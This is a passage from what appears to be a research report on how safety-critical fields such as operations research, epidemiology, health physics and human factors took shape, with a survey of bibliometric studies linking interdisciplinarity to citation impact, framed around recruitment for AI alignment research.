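Reliability engineers can reply that Leveson is criticizing component reliability, which is only part of their subject. In 1952 Carhart defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function under operational conditions, and included the people who operate and maintain it. A lander that crashes has failed by that definition, even if none of its parts failed. Henney and colleagues also wrote a chapter on designing equipment around human limits, a subject that researchers on human error have since taken much further.

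NASA's record also gives some support to traditional reliability work. In the 1990s the agency cut back on it under a policy called "faster, better, cheaper". Jones reports that nine of the first ten missions succeeded but four of the five in 1999 failed. One of the failures was the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost because English and metric units were confused. No part had worn out or broken, which fits Leveson's argument. But reliability programmes normally include more thorough checking and testing, which might have caught the error.

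Estimates of failure can also correct wishful thinking. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 24. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is far closer to both the engineers' estimate and the safety officer's count than to the managers' figure.

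The remaining disagreement is mostly about method. The lander counts as a failure under Carhart's definition, but an engineer couldn't use that definition to find the missing requirement beforehand. With Leveson's method, engineers start with the accidents they want to avoid and work out what controls and feedback would prevent them. This approach has roots in the systems ideas that cybernetics helped to spread. It can reveal gaps that a list of part failures would miss, but it doesn't produce a probability, which an official deciding whether a shuttle is safe enough to fly may still need.

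## What the cases share, tested on three further fields

Operations research, epidemiology and reliability engineering became professions, while other disciplines took up ideas from cybernetics, which never had many posts of its own. Since the 1960s sociologists have tried to explain why some new lines of research turn into fields. Their theories are mostly about university science, and disciplinary mix plays a smaller part in them than one might expect.

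### Careers, students and allies

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that the ideas for a new discipline are often available for a long time, in several countries, before a discipline forms around them. The discipline starts to grow where people can make a career of those ideas. This can happen through "role hybridization", in which someone takes a post in a second field and keeps using the methods of their first.

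Their example was Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychology laboratory at Leipzig in 1879. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, Wundt earned a doctorate in medicine and worked for years as a physiologist's assistant at Heidelberg. The university passed him over for the physiology chair in 1871, and in 1874 he took a chair in philosophy at Zürich. In 1875 he moved to a philosophy chair at Leipzig, where he used experimental methods from physiology to study philosophical questions about the mind.

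*Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980) questions whether this theory extends beyond Wundt. By 1909 he had employed 17 assistants, and only three had obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. Hill's move from an economics degree to a chair in medical statistics fits the theory quite well. Blackett fits it less well, because he went back to physics and operations research grew without him. Cybernetics is a better fit. Hardly anyone in the Macy group or the Ratio Club could make a career as a cyberneticist, so they kept their old careers.

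Mullins paid more attention to students. In Harvey's account of the model, a field's first small collaborations have to grow into a cluster, which normally has at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students at one or a few institutions. The Ratio Club hosted plenty of discussion but trained nobody, so it never reached the cluster stage. The model fits operations research badly, because military commands could assemble a section in months without waiting for students.

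Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) treated new fields as a kind of social movement in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They proposed that a movement is more likely to start when eminent researchers are dissatisfied with the prevailing approach. Its chances improve if it has money, jobs and equipment, places where members regularly meet potential recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to people in existing fields. In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel says good ideas are necessary, but the ones that win have champions who organise support for them. The Macy group had eminent members and a foundation's money, but its invitation-only meetings reached few people young enough to build a career on the subject.

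None of these theories requires a field to have founders from many disciplines. In Ben-David and Collins's account, one person who crosses a boundary is enough, and Mullins's clusters depend on a shared programme. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, list other causes, including new instruments and the attention of influential interest groups, and note that new fields often need several at once.

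### Collaboration networks

Network studies can compare more fields than historians can. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, linked any two authors who had written a paper together in eight areas of research, and counted how the links grew with the number of authors N:

links = A × N^α

If α is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows. Each time the number of authors doubles, links per author are multiplied by 2^(α−1). For research on cosmological inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe, α was 1.38, so each doubling added about 30%. For H5N1 bird flu it was 1.05, so each doubling added less than 4%.

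The researchers included cold fusion as a failed field. It had 1,637 authors and 871 publications, but its α was 0.99, so new authors mostly worked in separate small groups. It never developed a "giant component", the connected network of co-authors that came to include most authors in the successful fields.

Bettencourt and Kaiser thought bird flu research densified slowly because it was driven by public concern and had not yet produced its own methods. Most safety-critical fields also start from public concern, so slow densification would be a poor reason to dismiss one.

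The same measurements suggest that disciplinary mix has little effect on how a network becomes connected. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* describes researchers who study cosmic inflation and cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) as having similar training, while nanotechnology and sustainability science draw on many specialties. The two narrow fields had α values of 1.38 and 1.21, and the two broad ones had values of 1.36 and 1.27.

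Later work has weakened the claim that every successful field goes through this transition. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) used software to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics. Only 22 topics developed a dense giant component, 17 developed a loose one, and nine showed little or no sign of one. Some of the missing networks appeared in a database that better covered experimental work. In some topics, the giant component shrank or never formed if links expired after two years. *Scale-free identity* (2024) found no giant component in economic sociology or social network analysis, two established subjects. The transition therefore can't be used to test whether a field has succeeded. It would also be hard to look for in the 1940s, because Bettencourt and Kaiser suspect that it depends on postdocs moving between universities,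 which became standard only later.

### The four main cases side by side

The table compares the four fields on features that the theories and the histories suggest might matter.

| Feature | Operations research | Cybernetics | Epidemiology | Reliability engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source disciplines | Physics, mathematics, biology, physiology; law and other professions in America | Mathematics, engineering, physiology, psychiatry, psychology, social science | Medicine, then statistics | Engineering, physics, mathematics, statistics |
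| Share from the science that produced the hazard | Low: no weapons engineers among 17 people counted at Coastal Command | No particular hazard | None, since most of the diseases were natural | About a third: 3 of the 9 main founders were engineers |
| Common task | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to data | Strong, inside headquarters | No shared data | Strong, through death registers and hospitals | Partial, through incomplete failure reports |
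| Authority to change practice | Through commanders, if they listened | None | Indirect, through officials and other doctors | Through military contracts |
| Paying customer | Armed forces | None; a foundation paid for the American meetings | Governments | Defense Department |
| Later narrowing | Toward mathematics | Members kept their home disciplines | Toward graduates in public health | Toward standard statistical methods |

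The row on the science that produced the hazard needs the most judgement. The first operations research section came from a radar station, so its members had helped to build the equipment they studied, but not the enemy bombers that were the hazard. The row is still useful because the obvious recruits to AI alignment are machine-learning researchers, whose science produces the hazard.

The three fields that became professions had a common task, useful data, some way to reach people who could act on the results, and government funding. Only operations research had a really broad mix of disciplines. If those four features matter more than breadth, other successful safety-critical fields should have them too, whatever their founders studied.

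### Health physics

Health physicists protect people from radiation. The field took its name and much of its early staff from the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, which in 1942 was building the first nuclear reactor. Robert Stone, a radiologist, ran the laboratory's health division, but most of the first health physicists came from physics. Ernest Wollan and Karl Morgan had both studied cosmic rays, so they already knew how to measure weak radiation. Herbert Parker had calculated radium doses for cancer patients.

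The project gave them a task, funding and access to the plants. They could also collect their own data by having workers wear small meters and photographic film badges.

They took their first safety limit from earlier work on X-rays. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller had proposed keeping a worker's monthly exposure below a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. The skin-reddening dose was about 600 roentgens, so the limit was about 6 a month, or roughly 0.2 a day. An American committee halved the daily figure in 1934, and the bomb project adopted the lower limit.

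This reasoning assumed that a small enough dose does no harm. Geneticists disagreed, because Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose. A limit of 0.1 roentgen a day allows about 30 roentgens a year for someone who works six days a week. By the end of the 1950s the American limit had fallen to an average of about 5 a year in the equivalent unit, partly because of the geneticists' evidence.

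Health physics is therefore a clear case of a safety-critical field that people from the hazard's own science built quickly and well. Their training let them measure how much radiation a worker had received, but they needed biologists to work out how much was too much. The health physicists also worked for the organisation producing the radiation, which gave them access but may have made it harder for them to criticise the organisation.

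### Human factors

Human factors specialists fit equipment to the people who use it. During the Second World War, pilots of some American bombers kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The Army called in Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at its Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, who noticed that the two controls were next to each other and felt the same. He suggested putting a small rubber wheel on the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and American rules for airliners still specify similar shapes.

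After the war, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones (1947), psychologists at the same laboratory, asked pilots to describe mistakes they had made or seen others make with cockpit controls. They collected 460 accounts, and in about half of them the pilot had used the wrong control. This mistake was easy to make because layouts differed between aircraft. From left to right, the main engine levers were throttle, propeller and mixture in the B-25 bomber, but propeller, throttle and mixture in the C-47 transport. A pilot trained on the B-25 who reached for the left-hand lever to cut the power in a C-47 would have moved the propeller control instead.

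This is one of the better examples of a distant discipline changing how people saw a problem. Official reports called such accidents "pilot error", which implied that the remedy was better training or better pilots, while Fitts and Jones treated them as evidence about the cockpit. But psychology alone did not produce the change. Most psychologists in American military aviation during the war selected and classified recruits and did not question the cockpit's design. Chapanis and Fitts had access to pilots and aircraft, and worked for a service that could order different controls. An observant engineer could also have thought of the rubber wheel, although experimental training was more useful for later questions, such as which knob shapes people can tell apart by touch.

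The field narrowed less than operations research did. It had an American society by 1957, but universities still teach it in both psychology and engineering departments.

### Genetic toxicology

Genetic toxicologists test whether chemicals damage DNA. The geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist J. M. Robson showed in the 1940s that mustard gas causes mutations, but for about twenty years few people tested ordinary products for the same effect. In the late 1960s several prominent geneticists, including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, warned that food additives, drugs and pesticides might be harming future generations. In 1969 Alexander Hollaender, who had built up the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society.

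The founders had a common task, but at first they had no authority over the chemical industry, no customer for routine tests, and no cheap test. The biochemist Bruce Ames developed one in the early 1970s. He used bacteria with a mutation that stopped them from making histidine, a nutrient they need. A researcher puts the bacteria on a plate with almost no histidine, adds the chemical and some liver extract, and counts the colonies. The extract is included because the liver can turn harmless chemicals into harmful ones. Only bacteria that have mutated back can keep growing, so a large number of colonies means the chemical causes mutations.

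In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which allowed the government to require tests for mutations, among other effects. In 1977 Ames and Arlene Blum reported that tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas, caused mutations, and regulators banned it from children's clothing that year. In this case the field gained its customer and authority several years after it had organised itself, and partly as a result of organising.

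Frickel's history of the field, *Chemical Consequences*, describes a case that closely fits the theory of movements, with eminent critics, a well-equipped laboratory and a message that worried people outside genetics. It is a weak test, though, because Frickel studied the case before publishing the theory.

### Which features recur

The six fields that became professions each had a common task, obtained useful data, and came to influence someone who could change practice. Most had a government customer from early on. Genetic toxicology shows that founders can start without a customer or any authority if they can get both later.

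The breadth of the mix varied much more. Health physics began mainly with physicists, human factors with psychologists and genetic toxicology with geneticists. Coccia (2018), in *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields*, found something similar in research on the human microbiome, evolutionary robotics and astrobiology, where three to five disciplines accounted for more than 80% of the papers. He calls this a law, but three fields are limited evidence for one.

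The share of founders who came from the hazard's own science varied too, from most of the first health physicists to very few of the psychologists who studied cockpits. In all three new cases, the founders brought a method that the people already responsible for the problem lacked. The doctors in Chicago needed physicists' instruments, aircraft designers had not run experiments on pilots, and toxicologists had no quick test for mutations. This supports the narrower claim suggested by the epidemiology case, that a field should look for the particular skill it is missing.

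### Failed fields and the problem of survivors

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) studied several young fields for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker deciding how to support research on risks from advanced AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* includes two that stayed small: cryonics, which preserves dead people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists responded by keeping cryonicists out of their professional society. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful.

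Cold fusion has the same weakness as a comparison. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) groups it with polywater, a supposed new form of water, as a subject that quickly attracted many researchers and collapsed when others could not confirm the discovery. No mix of disciplines could have saved a field whose main finding was wrong. A better comparison would be a group that worked on a real hazard without success, like Edison's board in the First World War, which analysed submarine attacks soundly but had no influence over naval operations.

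Muehlhauser's account of bioethics offers a more useful contrast, between America and Europe. From the 1960s, transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions in both places. The American Medical Association largely left these to individual doctors, and a mixed group of theologians, philosophers, lawyers and others took them up. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. European medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The technology was much the same on both continents, so American bioethicists probably had more influence because the medical profession had left the subject open to outsiders. Philanthropists also helped, giving what Muehlhauser estimates was $10 million to $20 million up to the end of the 1970s.

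Studying only successful fields can disprove some claims. Health physics and epidemiology, for example, are counterexamples to the claim that a safety-critical field needs founders from many disciplines. But successes alone can't show that a feature improves a field's chances, and they are only weak evidence that it is necessary. Suppose 39% of all successful fields lacked good access to data. In a random sample of six, all six would still have it about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so finding it in all six cases here doesn't firmly rule out that possibility. These six are also not a random sample, since historians write about fields that left records and that people remember.

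Genetic toxicology had a version of this problem. In 1975 Ames's group reported that the bacterial test had detected 156 of 174 known carcinogens, or 90%. Many of those chemicals belonged to families already known to be reactive. When the US National Toxicology Program tried a different set of chemicals in 1987, the test detected only 20 of 44 carcinogens, or 45%.

The equivalent for new fields would be a list of attempts chosen without regard to outcome. Such a list was still far off in 2014, when Frickel told Muehlhauser in an interview that he wanted to compare movements across disciplines and decades but was still looking for a systematic way to identify them.

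## Measuring interdisciplinarity and its relation to citation impact

The histories of a few fields are too small a sample to show how much a broader mix of disciplines helps. Bibliometricians, who study research through publication records, have used much larger samples, comparing hundreds of thousands of papers to see whether those that draw on more disciplines receive more citations. Their results depend heavily on how they measure the mix and how long after publication they count citations.

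### Scoring a group of 17 scientists

One recruit counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists in Coastal Command's wartime section. If the physiologists and biologists are grouped as one discipline, life science, the section's variety, or number of disciplines, is four.

One common measure of balance, or how evenly the members divide among the disciplines, is

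balance = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

where n is the number of disciplines and each p is the share of members from one of them. The numerator is the Shannon entropy. Balance is 1 when all the shares are equal and approaches 0 when one discipline has nearly everyone. For Coastal Command it is 0.90.

Simpson diversity combines variety and balance:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

It is the chance that two members come from different disciplines, if someone picks one at random, puts that person back and picks again. For Coastal Command,

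D = 1 − (3² + 4² + 2² + 8²) / 17² = 1 − 93/289 ≈ 0.68

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equally sized disciplines that would have the same score. Here it is 289/93, or about 3.1, which is below four because there are so many life scientists.

The score depends on how the scorer divides the disciplines. Physicists, mathematicians and astronomers share a good deal of training, so a scorer might reasonably put them in one category. The same section members would then count as nine physical and mathematical scientists and eight life scientists, and the section's diversity would fall to 1 − 145/289 ≈ 0.50, the equivalent of about two equally sized disciplines.

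The Rao-Stirling index, named after C. R. Rao and Andy Stirling, reduces this problem by including disparity, or how different the disciplines are. It adds up, over every pair of different disciplines, the distance between them times both of their shares:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Each distance d runs from 0 for identical disciplines to 1 for completely unrelated ones, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The result is the average distance between the disciplines of two members picked at random. If every distance between different disciplines were 1, the result would equal Simpson diversity.

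Suppose, with invented distances, that physics is 0.2 from astronomy and 0.3 from mathematics, mathematics is 0.4 from astronomy, and the life sciences are 0.8 from all three. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a physicist with a mathematician, 6 to pair a physicist with an astronomer, 8 to pair a mathematician with an astronomer, and 72 to pair a life scientist with anyone else, so

Δ = 2 × (0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.8 × 72) / 289 ≈ 0.45

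Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from pairs that include a life scientist. If the section had hired eight chemists instead, at a distance of 0.4 from the others, its Simpson diversity would still be 0.68 but its Rao-Stirling index would be only 0.25.

Merging the physical and mathematical scientists lowers the Rao-Stirling index by 12%, from 0.45 to 0.40, but lowers Simpson diversity by 27%. Rafols and Meyer's example of nanoscience shows why this matters for new fields. Web of Science, the leading citation database, has a separate category for nanoscience, but its distance from general materials science is only about 0.035, so counting it separately hardly changes a paper's Rao-Stirling score.

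Bibliometricians usually calculate the distance between two subjects from how similar their citation patterns are, but Rafols and Meyer call the choice of method "inevitably value laden".

A high score is also not a measure of achievement. The 24 core members of the Macy conferences whose discipline is known score 0.83 on Simpson diversity, although their categories are finer than Coastal Command's. The first class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, with 22 physicians and one engineer, scores 0.08.

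### Counting authors or counting references

The same formulas work for the fields of a paper's authors and for the subjects in its reference list. *Identifying interdisciplinarity through the disciplinary classification of co-authors of scientific publications* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2012) used Italy's official classification of professors to study 167,179 publications. Biologists wrote 44% of their publications with someone from another broad area, such as medicine or chemistry. The share was only 17% for mathematicians and computer scientists, whom the classification groups together.

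The mix of fields among a paper's authors is loosely related to the mix of subjects it cites. In the 2018 comparison by Abramo and colleagues, papers by authors from several fields within one broad area cited 7.3 subject categories on average, and those whose authors spanned three or more areas cited 10.5. But the number of categories also rose with team size. Among papers with authors from exactly two fields, the average was 7.2 with two authors and 10.1 with six. Citation habits also differ by discipline. Biologists writing alone cited 11 categories on average, more than the typical paper with authors from several fields, while mathematicians and computer scientists writing alone cited about four.

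A paper may also cite another discipline but integrate very little of it. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, a January 2026 study of how papers use their citations, found that authors engage more deeply with work from their own discipline. They cite other disciplines relatively often to define a term or support a claim. A computer scientist who takes a definition of trust from a psychology paper makes the reference list more varied without learning much psychology. *Does interdisciplinary breadth shape research data sharing and citation impact?* warns against treating the range of concepts in an article as evidence that people from different disciplines worked on it.

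Some researchers instead measure an article's interdisciplinarity by counting the subjects of the papers that cite it. *Machine learning misclassification networks reveal a citation advantage of interdisciplinary publications only in high-impact journals* points out that highly cited articles will tend to look interdisciplinary on this measure simply because more papers cite them. A study that used this measure to test whether interdisciplinary papers are cited more would find a link almost automatically.

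### Citations after three, five and thirteen years

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, examined 646,669 articles from 2001. They calculated seven common measures of interdisciplinarity from the reference lists and used factor analysis, which finds the patterns underlying a set of correlated measures, to extract separate scores for variety, balance and disparity. They then related each score to citations up to 2013, comparing articles within the same journal and adjusting for international collaboration and the numbers of authors, pages and references.

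Over 13 years, articles with variety one standard deviation above average received about 1.5% more citations. The same increase in disparity was associated with about 6% more citations, and the same increase in balance with about 2.4% fewer. Over the first three years, articles with greater variety or disparity received fewer citations, and balance had no clear association with citations.

These effects are small. In the same models, doubling the number of authors was associated with about 12% more citations over 13 years, and doubling the number of pages with about 32% more.

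Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the finding about balance. Research that draws equally on several disciplines may fail more often, because their ways of working are hard to combine into something useful. Or it may be just as good, but readers trained in one discipline may not recognise its value. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015) studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics. They counted citations over five years and compared each article with others from the same subject and year. Greater variety was again associated with more citations and greater balance with fewer, but greater disparity was also associated with fewer. The Rao-Stirling index showed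 no relation to citations, probably because its components have opposite associations with them.

The table shows the change in citations for a one-standard-deviation increase in each property. The baseline for the five-year figures is an article that would otherwise receive the average number of citations for its subject and year.

| Study | Citation period | Variety | Balance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
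| Wang and colleagues | 3 years | −1.3% | No clear effect | −2.3% |
| Yegros-Yegros and colleagues | 5 years | About +17% | About −9% | About −5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 13 years | +1.5% | −2.4% | About +6% |

The five-year study found a much larger effect of variety partly because its main model does not adjust for the length of the reference list. A longer list tends to cover more subjects, and papers with long lists may be cited more for other reasons, as they were in Wang's data. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues left out this adjustment because interdisciplinary work may need more references, and they report that a rougher adjustment mostly gave results in the same direction.

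The disagreement about disparity matters more for recruitment, because disparity distinguishes hiring an anthropologist from hiring another kind of engineer. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to Wang and colleagues' use of factor analysis, which they consider vague. But Wang and colleagues also tested the average distance between the cited subjects, nearly the same measure that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used, and long-term citations still rose with it.

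The citation period is a better explanation. In Wang's data, changing only the citation period turned the effect of disparity from negative to positive, so a negative effect at five years is not surprising. Journals may also contribute. If papers that combine distant subjects tend to appear in journals with fewer readers, a comparison across journals will include that disadvantage, but a comparison within each journal will not. Neither explanation is certain, because the two studies also differ in their subjects and in their adjustments for countries and institutions.

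### Delayed recognition

Bibliometricians call a slow start of this kind delayed recognition. Wang and colleagues measured it with

delay = 1 − (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁) / ((n − 1) × Cₙ)

where Cᵢ is the total number of citations by the end of year i and n is the number of years. Suppose two papers each have 12 citations after four years. If the running totals for the first paper are 6, 9, 11 and 12, its delay is 1 − 26/36 ≈ 0.28. If those for the second are 1, 3, 7 and 12, its delay is 1 − 11/36 ≈ 0.69. An increase of one standard deviation in disparity went with an increase in delay of about 0.01, which is clearly detectable in so many papers but small.

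Other work suggests a longer wait for citations to peak. Liu's University of Hong Kong blog post, *Interdisciplinarity and Citation Impact*, summarises a 2024 study by Zhang, Wang, Du and Havlin, which found that citations peaked on average after seven years for highly interdisciplinary papers, five for moderately interdisciplinary papers and three for the least interdisciplinary. A funder who ranks recent alignment papers by citations is therefore likely to undervalue those that draw on distant disciplines, even if citations are a good guide in the long run.

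### The case for a middle level

Several studies find that moderately interdisciplinary papers are cited most. Chakraborty (2017), in *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences*, collected more than two million computer science papers and measured how widely each paper's references and keywords ranged over 24 subfields. Chakraborty then divided the range of scores into five equal parts. Papers in the lowest and highest parts received fewer citations in their first five years than those in the middle and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%.

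This study is the closest of these to AI research, but it measures interdisciplinarity only within computer science. It counts a machine-learning paper that cites work on databases as interdisciplinary, and its data contain no psychology or economics papers. The comparison also does not adjust for the number of authors, and five years may be too short to measure the citation impact of the most interdisciplinary papers.

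Larivière and Gingras (2010) had found a similar pattern across all subjects, using the share of references to other disciplines. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with that measure, and citations in their fitted curve were highest when about 40% of references went to other subject categories. Yet in the same articles, citations rose steadily with the Rao-Stirling index. Whether papers appear to lose citations when they mix disciplines too much therefore depends on how mixing is measured.

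The amount of mixing associated with the most citations also depends on which property one measures. In the curves that Yegros-Yegros and colleagues fitted, citations peaked at about 18 cited categories, but the median article cited only eight. For disparity, the peak was at a distance of about 0.29, and the median article was at 0.60. The researchers concluded that highly cited papers tend to draw on several neighbouring subjects and to cite each of the others sparingly.

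Uzzi and colleagues (2013) measured unusual combinations more directly, by looking at which pairs of journals appear together in reference lists. According to Yegros-Yegros and colleagues' summary of the study, papers were most likely to become highly cited if most of their combinations were conventional and a small proportion were unusual. An average would hide this pattern, because a paper with 90 ordinary pairs and 10 very unusual ones can have the same average distance as a paper with 100 slightly unusual pairs. This pattern may also help explain Wang's results, since a paper with a clear home discipline and a few distant sources would have high disparity and low balance.

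### Teams and rejected papers

Studies that classify authors by field are more relevant to recruitment than studies of reference lists. In *Do interdisciplinary research teams deliver higher gains to science?*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2017) compared citations through the end of 2015 for 71,633 Italian publications from 2004 to 2008. In 47 of the 72 fields they examined, papers with authors from several fields did not differ significantly from papers with authors from one. Mixed teams did better in 20 fields and worse in five.

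If the study used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant differences among 72, so some of these effects are probably real. But the comparison did not adjust for the number of authors, and mixed teams are often larger. The study separately examined 110 pairs of fields that often work together, but 93 were within a single broad area, such as two branches of medicine, so this part provides little evidence about combinations as distant as physics and physiology. Two of the researchers later cited the study as showing that interdisciplinary teams deliver higher gains, although the original paper called its answer "mixed".

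In *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships*, Mishra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the variety, balance and disparity of coauthors' expertise in nearly 900,000 biomedical articles from 1991 to 2014. They inferred each author's expertise from the topics of their earlier papers and adjusted citations for differences between fields. Articles that scored higher on a combined measure of the three properties tended to receive more citations. When the researchers analysed the properties separately, citations fell as balance or disparity increased. As variety increased, citations fell at first and then rose at high levels.

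Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful teams cover many topics but keep a shared focus. Diversity mattered less than the journal, the authors' earlier citation record and the number of authors, and its effect sometimes reversed for larger teams. Authors' earlier papers are also an imperfect record of their training.

*Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) reports a more favourable result for research on reusing and recycling materials. Papers by authors from two or more disciplines tended to receive more citations than single-discipline papers with the same number of authors. The number of authors therefore doesn't explain the difference, but reputation might, since researchers with better reputations may also find it easier to attract collaborators from other disciplines.

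Nearly all these studies include only published papers, which can bias the comparison. Suppose scientists submit 100 papers from one discipline and 100 that mix disciplines, and in each group half would receive ten citations and half would receive 20. If journals accept all the single-discipline papers but only the mixed papers that would receive 20 citations, the published averages will be 15 and 20. The mixed papers will seem better only because journals were more selective with them.

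*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analyzed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals, including those that were rejected. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of a manuscript's references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the diversity of its topic, judged from the title and abstract, was associated with a chance 1.2 percentage points lower. There was no penalty for manuscripts that were diverse in both, or for those sent to journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary.

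So editors and reviewers treated some mixed papers more harshly, but only slightly. A bias of this size could distort the small effects in the citation studies without explaining all of them. The bias also suggests that a new field can remove part of the penalty by starting journals that welcome mixed work. Reliability engineers and cognitive scientists both did this early on, although the cognitive scientists' journal did not stay very mixed.

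Measures based on the meaning of a text may eventually replace reference counts. *Beyond citation-based metrics* uses a language model to compare texts, and its results partly disagree with those of the two 2015 studies. According to the paper, this is partly because it uses a different measure, and its sample and time period can't fully reproduce the older curves.

### What citations miss about preventing harm

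A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, whether to use it, to criticise it or to acknowledge a familiar idea. Many papers on cold fusion presumably cited the original claim, which other laboratories could not confirm. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues mention a survey in which highly cited biomedical scientists associated their most cited papers more with steady progress and synthesis than with disruptive or surprising ideas.

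Safety-critical research often has its main effect outside journals. E. J. Williams's work on depth charges mattered because Coastal Command changed the settings and sank more U-boats. Alphonse Chapanis's rubber wheel helped pilots who would never write a paper citing it. In AI, a test that leads a company not to release a dangerous system may remain confidential, and would then receive no citations.

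The error may be worse for interdisciplinary work. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) argues that citation counts are probably less useful for judging such work because people outside universities are more likely to decide part of its value. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which research relevant to local needs tended to combine distant subjects fairly evenly. In their own results, this kind of mixture had the lowest citation impact.

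Mentions in policy documents come somewhat closer to measuring practical effect. A study by Hu, Huang and Bu, cited in *Journal Publications in Medicine* (2025), reports that interdisciplinary research on COVID-19 was mentioned more in these documents. But officials can mention a study without acting on it, or act on it and fail. To measure prevention, researchers would still need a comparison like Snow's between the two water companies.

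### From papers to the make-up of a field

Even if citations measured safety perfectly, results about papers would not show whom a field should recruit, because a field can be diverse while every paper in it is narrow. Suppose five disciplines each supply a fifth of the researchers, who write only with people from their own discipline. The field's Simpson diversity is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80, but each paper's author list scores zero. The researchers might still learn from other disciplines by reading, arguing at conferences or using each other's data.

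The best level of mixing may also be higher for a field than for a paper. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest this for research groups, because a risky paper that fails can still contribute to later work. Several studies reviewed by Xiang and colleagues found that interdisciplinary papers vary more in their success than other papers. An author who publishes two papers a year may sensibly avoid that risk, but a field can build on the successes and abandon the failures. This is a reasonable argument for including more combinations of distant disciplines in a field than in its average paper, although nobody has yet shown how many more.

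There is little direct evidence about larger units such as research programmes and universities, and the findings differ. Rinia and colleagues (2001) measured the share of papers that Dutch physics research programmes published outside physics. Programmes with a larger share received fewer citations, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for each field's citation habits. *The value of interdisciplinary exposure* found that doctoral dissertations had more impact at universities with a wider range of disciplines. However, it measured impact as citations divided by downloads, so of two dissertations with the same number of citations, the one with fewer downloads would score higher.

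A diversity index is a poor guide to whom to recruit next. Recruiting a poet would have raised the Coastal Command section's Rao-Stirling index from 0.45 to 0.50, if we assume for illustration that poetry is at a distance of 0.9 from every other member's discipline. Recruiting a ninth life scientist would have left the index at about 0.45, even if that person was Cecil Gordon, the biologist behind one of the section's largest gains.

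## What happens to researchers who change field

Researchers recruited from a distant discipline usually have to change field, and much of the burden falls on them. Small moves are common. *Specialization vs diversification in research activities* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2017) examined what Italian science professors published from 2004 to 2008. In seven of the eight branches of physics, at least 70% of the professors had published on more than one topic, judging by the journals' subject categories. But pivoting to a distant topic is riskier than a small move such as publishing one paper in a chemistry journal, which puts a physicist at very little risk.

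### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured the size of such moves in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they counted how often an author's earlier work cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists of counts, a and b:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 0 if both lists contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no journal in common. Suppose 80% of a researcher's earlier references were to a physics journal and 20% to a mathematics journal. A new paper that cites the physics journal and a biology journal equally often is a pivot of about 0.31, and one that cites only the biology journal is a pivot of 1.

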